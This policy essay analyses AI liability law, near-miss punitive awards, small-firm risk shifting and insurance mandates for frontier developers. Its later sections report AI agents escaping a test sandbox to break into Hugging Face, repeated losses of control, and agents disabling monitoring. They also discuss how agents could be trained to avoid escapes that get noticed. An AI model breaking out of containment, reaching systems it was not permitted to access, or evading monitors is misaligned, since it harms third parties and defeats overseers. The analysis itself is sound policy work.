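A low price is poor evidence that a developer takes little care over safety. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China attribute Chinese developers' low prices partly to state investment and subsidized computing, and accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy capabilities from American models. If these claims are right, a Chinese developer could spend as much on safety as an American one and still charge less.

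Tests of safeguards provide more direct evidence. Just Security (2026) describes US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. These results suggest that DeepSeek took less care to prevent misuse. They are weaker evidence about other Chinese developers, or about the chance that a system causes a catastrophe on its own.

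Chinese policy gives some weight to safety. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that a central Chinese regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026), Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a July 2026 speech but also called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Official statements cannot show how much care a laboratory takes, however.

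For a fair comparison between jurisdictions, researchers would need to match models by capability and by whether users can download them, since anyone can strip safeguards from open weights wherever the developer is based. They would then measure how much serious harm each model enables, how thoroughly its developer tests it, and whether bad results ever delay a release. To attribute any difference to liability, they would also need to follow the same kind of work before and after it moved. If the danger was no greater afterward, the move changed who earned the money but did not make the public less safe.

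The difference matters a great deal in the earlier illustration of a $900 million release with large external benefits. If k = 10 makes the American developer cancel and no other developer releases the system, society loses $5,240 million. If a foreign developer facing k = 0.5 releases it instead, that developer takes slightly too little care and the world loses only $61 million, though the profit goes abroad. A foreign developer facing k = 0.1 takes no care, and the loss is $1,340 million.

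Substitution therefore reduces the harm from excessive awards when the system is valuable, but it can also prevent an accurate award from keeping a system off the market when the system is not worth its danger. The earlier system with $400 million in profit and no external benefits would not be released at k = 1. If a foreign developer facing k = 0.1 released it instead, the world would lose $1.6 billion.

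### Passing dangerous work to small companies

A developer can also shift risk without relocating. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets faces a 10% chance of a $20 billion award over one of its services, so it expects to pay $2 billion. If it could transfer the service and all the liability to a startup worth $50 million, the expected payment would fall to at most $5 million. The two companies could split the saving of nearly $2 billion through the price of a license.

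Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the incentive to avoid liability by moving dangerous work to small companies in industries that exposed workers to substances that cause disease many years later. The long delay gives companies time to separate dangerous work from their main assets, and a small contractor may have closed before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability to substantial increases in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in the 1970s, such as new federal workplace safety rules, make it harder to isolate the effect of liability.

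Alberini and Austin recount a well-known example. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then it was worth only $32, and it never paid. Allied had also been illegally discharging Kepone, so the contractor was not the only careless company.

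Alberini and Austin tested whether such cases were typical by comparing toxic spills across states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found evidence consistent with companies passing riskier processes to smaller firms, and thought the practice was widespread.

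The later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of spills. Small companies may have specialized in riskier processes, but the number of small companies did not necessarily grow. This weakens the case that liability leads to many new companies, though existing small companies could still take over the dangerous work.

AI developers would find it hard to copy Allied's strategy when training the most advanced models, because a company with few assets can't usually afford the computing power. Small companies can more easily adapt those models, connect them to other software and run them as agents. A near miss might also come to light within days, which would leave an AI contractor much less time to disappear than a contractor whose workers develop cancer decades later.

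The law could keep the original developer responsible after the developer licenses a model. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable for certain wrongful acts by an AI system if neither the user nor the company that modified the system had intended or could have foreseen them. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer could still be liable for its own careless design, but would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. That exception would give a large developer a reason to leave the most dangerous modifications to companies that could not pay for the resulting harm.

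## Studies of firms that do not pay for their worst harms

Small contractors that can't pay for the harm they cause are an example of the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell showed that under strict liability, such a company takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also has less reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear.

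Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and no insurance, the possible harm is $1 trillion, and courts do not make developers pay for near misses. The developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so k is 0.1. In the earlier illustration, a developer with a k of 0.1 spends nothing on care.

A clear negligence standard can work when the developer has fewer assets than strict liability requires. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the best level of care only if it had the full $1 trillion, but about $370 billion would be enough to make it meet the negligence standard. With $100 billion, it would still do better to ignore the standard.

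### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer chooses between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Suppose it has $900 billion. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $9 billion either way, because it can't lose more than it has. Under negligence, if the cautious release raised its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points, caution would reduce its expected loss by $900 million.

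That is a real incentive, but caution would reduce the expected harm by $40 billion. Even if a cautious release guaranteed that the developer would escape liability, the guarantee would be worth only $9 billion to the developer.

Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give a company's general counsel more influence, because the counsel can tell executives that meeting or exceeding the best testing practices offers some protection from insolvency. Under strict liability, the counsel loses that argument, and more decisions are left to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk.

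He gives a second example in a footnote. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programs. The table adds the expected losses, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
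| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, which costs it $60 million including the expected loss. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program. His numbers support this only for the advanced program, which the developer would adopt if it thought a court was more than 60% likely to accept it as reasonable. The developer would never pay $200 million for the comprehensive program, because it expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing. If a court insisted on the comprehensive program, the developer would therefore choose the basic one.

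With more assets, the developer would make the right choice under either rule. It would adopt the comprehensive program with $30 billion in assets under a clear negligence standard, and with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence helps more in the trillion-dollar example because the precaution there makes the disaster smaller but no less likely. A company that the disaster would bankrupt either way gains nothing from making it smaller, but making it less likely saves the company money under either rule.

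Weil's near-miss awards address the same gap by charging the developer while it can still pay. For the developer with $900 billion, the expected harm beyond its assets is $1 billion for the cautious release and $41 billion for the profitable one, so an accurate charge would make it pay the full $40 billion difference. If a near miss were 10% likely, the awards would be $10 billion and $410 billion, and the developer could afford both.

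The awards work less well for the developer with $5 billion. If it has no safety program, the expected harm beyond its assets is $3.9 billion, so it could pay an accurate award only if a near miss were at least 78% likely. A company that small needs insurance or a bond (money it sets aside or a guarantee it buys) before it starts work.

### Oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or buy equivalent cover. Before the rule took full effect, a driller could go bankrupt and leave the state to seal its wells, which can pollute groundwater if left unsealed. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, so companies that had relied on bankruptcy had to adjust the most.

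Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing producers already under it with similar ones not yet under it. He could do this because each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state had assigned the renewal months.

Many small producers left the industry. Among the smallest fifth, 28.3% exited in the year of the change, up from 16.5% the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*. Among the largest fifth, the exit rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output from the smallest four-fifths of producers fell by about 5%, with no comparable drop at license renewal in the surrounding years.

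Environmental outcomes also improved. The number of unsealed wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% overall, with the decline among small producers and no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69%, or by 51% in a comparison with neighboring Louisiana.

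The evidence on exits and output is the strongest because the assigned renewal dates provide a natural comparison. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies. He checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rest was high-cost and may have done more harm than good. The fall in activity in Texas was therefore largely a benefit, because bankruptcy had been subsidizing companies that could not cover their risks.

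The Texas bonds were also small. They started at $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells, while sealing one well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small bond requirement can evidently screen out the least solvent companies even if it covers only part of the possible harm.

Companies can still pass their liabilities on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells often change hands late in life, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue companies. After a transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be sealed. A bond attached to the well would prevent this better than one based on its first owner's finances.

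### Factories whose parent companies stopped paying

The law moved in the opposite direction in 1998, when the Supreme Court made it easier for American corporations to avoid paying for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, companies must pay to clean up toxic sites they created, at an average cost of $43 million per site. When a subsidiary went broke, some federal courts had made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting facility.

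In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared factories in regions where the decision changed the law with factories in regions that already had the narrower rule. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 factories each. They made the comparisons among factories with the same parent and among factories using the same chemicals, which rules out many other explanations.

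Over the next five years, factories whose parent companies had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. Investment in cleaner production methods fell by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not change, so the extra pollution came from less care.

The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where protection for the parent matters most. It was also larger when the parent was near financial distress or when its managers' pay rewarded risk-taking. Akey and Appel found that the share prices of the parents most exposed to the decision rose by about 1% around the oral arguments, so investors seem to have understood the decision's value to those firms.

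An increase of 5% to 9% is much smaller than the illustration would predict for a large fall in k. But the decision changed only what parent companies expected to pay if a subsidiary failed, and other environmental rules still applied. AI developers face fewer comparable rules, so they might respond more strongly. A developer could also copy the parent-subsidiary structure by releasing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets.

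### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Insurance can make a small company pay for large risks only if its premium reflects how dangerous the company is. American gas stations provide a test. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered leaks for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

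Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, the share of Michigan facilities with leaks fell by more than 20% relative to the other states. This meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Leaks fell mainly because owners replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked.

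Owners with private insurance might have kept leaks secret to hold their premiums down, which would make the switch look better than it was. The researchers think this unlikely because the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and inspectors would usually find the leak when the owner closed or replaced the tank.

The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show what uninsured stations would have done. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance also has an advantage over fines and safety rules. Small companies can escape fines through bankruptcy, and regulators lack the staff to check every company's precautions, but they can easily confirm that a company is insured. The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* reports their estimate that leaks fell to about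 65% of the number expected without the switch, a larger reduction than the other study found.

Tank insurers could calculate premiums from thousands of past leaks. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have no past catastrophes to use, and would also need a way to check precautions that are much harder to inspect than a tank's steel wall.

### Nuclear power as a model for AI

Nuclear insurers have faced a similar shortage of data since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to protect the public and encourage companies to build reactors. Under the act, the operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual installments. With roughly 95 reactors, total cover is about $16 billion.

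Operators owe nothing beyond that amount, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so their liability is close to strict. The act also forbids punitive damages against any defendant whose liability the federal government has agreed to cover.

The cap is an implicit subsidy because operators don't pay to insure against harm above it. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised that to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest even though engineers had studied reactors for decades, and juries would have much less evidence when putting a dollar value on an AI catastrophe.

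*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. It would apply to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap set well above its assets, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that this would also correct for developers' optimism. The companies that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and with insurance premiums they would have to pay for it in advance.

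He expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work, as they do in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When one utility's two top executives ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

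Trout's comparison is persuasive about inspections, but nuclear operators have other strong reasons to be careful. A federal agency licenses every plant, and a serious accident usually destroys the reactor. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. An AI developer might be able to retrain its system after an accident and carry on. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so there are also fewer to share the cost. If five companies split a $200 billion guarantee equally, each would have to promise $40 billion.

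Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a high cap. He argues that a much higher cap would reduce activity without making developers more careful, because there is a limit to what they can do about such rare events. For the developer with $100 billion in assets, insurance up to $200 billion would raise k from 0.1 to 0.2 against a $1 trillion catastrophe. In the illustration, spending on care would rise from nothing to $139 million, and the extra cost to society would fall from $1,340 million to about $480 million. Caps above $200 billion would improve care further in the illustration, so Trout's argument depends on useful precautions running out sooner than they do there.

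Weil criticizes limited liability as a poorly targeted subsidy, and the same criticism applies to a cap. A cap also gives the largest subsidy to the systems with the worst possible outcomes. A developer that reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster would lower its expected liability no more than if the disaster could have cost only $200 billion. The harm above the cap is much larger for AI than for nuclear power, since no reactor accident could cause human extinction. Trout would leave the harm that private insurers can't cover to his proposed government program.

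### The market for AI insurance

Insurers have been reducing the AI risk they cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

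That fear is specific to AI. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and if it fails, they could all make claims on the same day. Insurers normally depend on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

Other companies have started selling AI insurance. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays when an AI product performs badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with a safety standard. These policies mostly cover ordinary failures at businesses that sell or use AI, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

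Leading developers can get more insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 15% of the $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial example.

Insurance might not pay any of a punitive award. California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, and many leading developers are based in California. A law that created punitive awards for near misses and required developers to insure against them would therefore have to override this rule. When insurers withdraw coverage, the awards also grow, because the cut-off for uninsurable harm falls.

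Requiring insurance would not automatically make developers safer, because insured developers have less reason to take care (moral hazard). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. They can also increase risk by underpricing it to win business, or by encouraging customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

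Trout expects insurance to do the most good when the possible victims are bystanders and the harm is catastrophic. Even without insurance, a company has a reason to avoid injuring its customers, because they will stop buying its product. But they may keep buying a product that endangers strangers. He finds that frontier AI meets both conditions and has other problems that insurance could correct, including a race for market share and overconfident founders.

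The present market is unlikely to correct these problems. Trout recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Their coverage would come from a single specialized insurer, which they would ideally own together. They could not satisfy the mandate by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. He thinks a broad mandate covering routine risks would do less good.

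Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from a mandate, though he states that it did not fund the research. His proposal for a jointly owned insurer does not obviously promote a startup's business. However, a single insurer could misjudge the risk, and its error would affect every developer at once, with no competing insurer's prices to reveal it.

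### Does bankruptcy also limit overdeterrence?

In the illustration, bankruptcy also partly limits the damage from excessive awards, because no company can lose more than it has. But it can also lead a company to take too little care when the award is too high.

The release in the earlier example has $900 million in profit and $5 billion in external benefits. Bankruptcy makes no difference to a developer with $100 billion in assets. If a near miss has a 10% chance of happening whatever the developer does, this developer still cancels the release at k = 10, and society loses $5,240 million.

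At k = 1, a developer with $8 billion spends $460.5 million on care and releases the system, just as a richer company would. At k = 10, it responds differently. That much care would no longer keep the award within its assets, and the extra care needed to do so would cost too much. If it takes no care, it has a 10% chance of losing its entire $8 billion, an expected loss of $800 million. It therefore releases the system without taking care and expects to keep $100 million.

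Society loses $1,340 million compared with an accurate award, much less than if the developer had canceled. If the system didn't benefit outsiders, though, canceling would have cost society only $240 million, and the careless release would be worse. A developer with less than about $6.6 billion takes no care even at k = 1, so larger awards can't improve its behavior. Legislators worried about small developers would do better to require insurance than to raise punitive damages.

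An unexpected award can destroy a developer without having affected its precautions. If a developer took the best level of care and still had a near miss, an accurate award would be $2 billion. A jury that overestimated the danger tenfold would award $20 billion, which would bankrupt any developer worth less than that.

A company can keep doing useful work after it files for bankruptcy. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for interfering with a merger. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987, settled for $3 billion and kept operating. A bankrupt AI developer could likewise keep its models running for customers, even if its shareholders lost their investment.

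An AI company may be harder to preserve than an oil company, because its researchers can leave for a competitor within days and its models soon become outdated. If a developer's failure cost its customers and the wider public $20 billion, a 10% chance of that failure would be an expected loss of $2 billion, as much as the original risk of catastrophe in Weil's example. A government that feared such a loss might rescue the company. Developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard".

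When a court liquidates a bankrupt American company, ordinary creditors are generally paid before plaintiffs collect punitive damages. A developer with $30 billion in assets and $25 billion in debt might therefore have only $5 billion left for a near-miss award. Because its lenders would be paid first, they would have little reason to ask how dangerous its systems were.

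## A real AI near miss and the bills that would price such events

The calculations so far have used invented incidents, but a real one occurred in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED noted that OpenAI had not told them to break into another company. The incident is a fair test of Weil's proposal because the damage was small enough to compensate, and agents that escape their developer's control could plausibly do much worse.

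### The losses and the lawsuits

Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's early account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), also reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the company's public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators, but gave no dollar figure for any of this. The agents also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

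Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described it as a startup of about 200 people without the legal resources or the will to fight in court. Delangue asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defenses. That amount would pay for protection against future attacks, so it does not measure what the July attack cost.

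Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, sued in September to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. The suit does not seek damages. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the nonprofit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own.

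California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. California is seeking restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation, and court orders to stop the violations. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

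The penalty could be almost any size, depending on what the court counts as a violation. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If the court counted each agent as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $3.5 million. If it instead counted a million people whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, the penalty would be $5 billion. Neither sum depends on how likely a catastrophe was.

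The nuisance claim comes closer to addressing the danger, because a court can order a defendant to remove a hazard before it does more harm. In a California case over lead paint, three manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after courts held them responsible for cleaning up older homes. A similar order against OpenAI would make it pay for better containment. The judge would have to decide what precautions were adequate but would not have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe.

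No jury can award punitive damages for a near miss in either suit, because neither plaintiff is asking for compensation. Weil's proposal would give Hugging Face a much stronger reason to go to court, because the victim would collect the punitive award. Lawyers would be eager to take the case for a share of the award, so a small victim with few legal resources could still sue.

### What a court would have to estimate

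A jury would first have to decide whether to base punitive damages on the July test alone or on OpenAI's whole program of testing powerful models with some safeguards removed. The choice matters because, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the jury based damages on the whole program, Hugging Face should receive only its share of the total. Otherwise, OpenAI would pay again for the same risk when later plaintiffs sued.

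Some parts of Weil's formula would be easier to apply here than in most cases. With so many losses of control, at least one near miss was probably very likely, so the award would need little correction for rarity. The elasticity also looks high, because better isolation would have prevented the break-in and would reduce the risk of a disaster caused by agents escaping from a test.

The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the test. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and Axios reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping. Those facts would support a higher estimate of the risk. Incidents after July would not show what OpenAI should have known earlier.

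The hardest number to estimate is the chance that an escape would turn into a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get test answers and had no reason to cause wider harm. Hugging Face could reply that agents with a different task might have attacked a hospital or a power company with the same persistence. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, but the quoted warning gives no probability.

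The two hypothetical probabilities below, which are not estimates of the real danger, show how much depends on this. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million and the catastrophe would have killed a million people, a harm of $10 trillion at $10 million per life.

| Hypothetical chance of catastrophe | Punitive award | Punitive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | $1 million | 0.2 |
| 1% | $100 billion | 20,000 |

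The smaller award would barely affect OpenAI. The larger one would use up all the assets of a developer with $100 billion, and no court has approved a multiplier close to that size.

We can't tell from past incidents which is closer to the truth. If each of 80 losses of control had independently carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 45% chance that all 80 ended without one. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore compatible with both the $100 billion award and the $1 million one. It can rule out only much higher risks, such as 10% per incident. Even that conclusion assumes that the incidents were alike, when many may have been minor and later models may be more dangerous than earlier ones.

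A court would also have no earlier cases for comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the break-in as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Experts could study how the agents behaved and what they could do, which would be more informative than counting incidents. But a 100,000-fold difference is so large that two careful experts could narrow it considerably and still leave the jury to choose between a modest fine and bankruptcy.

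### What the proposed laws would charge

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that the institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, wants legislators to adopt. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm, which the institute defines as any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

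- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable to the victims for the full amount, and the developers would then divide the cost according to their responsibility. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model. The bill would also void contracts that make customers reimburse the developer, so a developer couldn't use one to pass the cost to a small company.

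The Hugging Face break-in falls well below the bill's thresholds, so the new strict liability would not help Hugging Face. The company could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill preserves existing law. The institute's summary mentions neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance.

The bill would work best for disasters that are large but that the developer can afford to pay for. A developer with $100 billion could fully compensate the victims of a $20 billion disaster, and under strict liability they would not have to prove what went wrong inside its laboratory. For a $1 trillion disaster, k would be only 0.1 even if the developer were certain to lose in court. For a $10 trillion disaster it would be 0.01, and for human extinction it would be zero. Any law that imposes liability only after a catastrophe has this defect, because the developer cannot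 pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

The thresholds also make liability jump suddenly. If a careful developer's model has caused 99 deaths in a year, the developer may owe nothing under negligence. One more death would make it strictly liable for all 100, or $1 billion at $10 million each. A developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute or hide the next death, and a developer far below it would gain much less by preventing one.

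Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concerns harm by AI agents, so it fits the Hugging Face case better. Wu describes it as an attempt to clarify when developers are liable for what their agents do. If the law helped Hugging Face recover its losses, it would also help with the first stage of a near-miss case, because punitive damages normally require a successful claim for compensation. But the developer would pay $5 million for a $5 million loss whether the chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100. Wu does not describe any additional charge for that risk.

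*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, a description that fits the break-in almost exactly. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The liability rule would again make the developer pay for the losses at Hugging Face but not for the wider danger, though evaluators could act on that danger directly. Most of the measures would take 18 months to begin.

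The Trump administration prefers existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how it should share responsibility with the companies that use its models. If victims of a $1 trillion disaster had only an even chance of winning, k for the developer with $100 billion would be 0.05.

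The table below compares the proposals for that developer and a $1 trillion catastrophe that leaves the courts working. The values of k are for the case where no court awards punitive damages for near misses.

| Proposal | Pays for Hugging Face's losses | Charges for the catastrophe that didn't happen | Likely k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Only through existing law | No | About 0.1 |
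| CLAIM Act draft | Probably | No sign of it | At most 0.1 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably | No sign of it | At most 0.1 |
| Existing law | Possibly | Very unlikely | Below 0.1 |

These laws could help even when k is 0.1 or less, where the developer in the earlier illustration spends nothing on care, because the same precautions can prevent small disasters and large ones. Suppose the developer's testing creates $2 billion of expected uninsurable harm and another $500 million of expected harm that it could pay for, and that care reduces both at the same rate. Under existing law, with an even chance of losing each case, the developer would spend about $112 million on care. If it were certain to pay, it would spend $251 million. The best amount would be $505 million.

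Making it easier to sue over ordinary harm could therefore close a good part of the gap without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It would do little about dangers that rarely cause smaller harm or that need separate precautions.

Criminal law could reach further, because the threat of prison does not depend on how much money a company has. An executive who expects a disaster to bankrupt the company would still fear prison. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, and the senators whose proposal Law360 covered want criminal as well as civil liability. But prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or recklessness, so an executive who never asked for a risk estimate would be harder to convict.

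### Why developers may hide near misses

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since whatever they find can become evidence against them. The recent suits give this argument some support. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring inside the company, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. Florida would have a weaker case if employees had never written such warnings.

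Even without a charge for near misses, developers have reasons to keep quiet about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. California also accuses it of refusing to give details of the rest and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and embarrassment, fear of regulation or fear of lawsuits could each explain the silence.

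On the other hand, one company's disclosure has led to another's. Novak reports that Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's admission and published its findings at the end of July. At the time, no court had ever made a developer pay for a near miss. Anthropic might have been less willing to look if each incident could have cost it $20 billion.

Weil concedes that developers might suppress small warning incidents without reducing the large risk, so he gives the elasticity a lot of weight. A developer would owe large punitive damages if an agent escaped from a test but small ones if it wasted a customer's computing time, and would therefore gain most by preventing incidents like the escape.

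This helps a court decide which incidents to punish, but it can't control how a developer prevents them. OpenAI could stop its agents from escaping by building a stronger test environment, or it could train them to avoid escapes that someone is likely to notice. Both would reduce the number of visible escapes, but the stronger environment would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, while the training might leave that risk unchanged or increase it. Weil's formula assigns an elasticity to the injury, but here the elasticity depends on which remedy the developer chooses. If the training works, there is no injury, and so no trial where a jury could learn which remedy was used.

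The weighting also has no effect on a developer that hides an incident, because hiding isn't a precaution and so has no elasticity. Suppose the accurate award for a near miss is $20 billion and a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming to light. Hiding it cuts the developer's expected payment from $20 billion to $5 billion. A penalty for concealment would have to add at least $60 billion to the award to remove that advantage.

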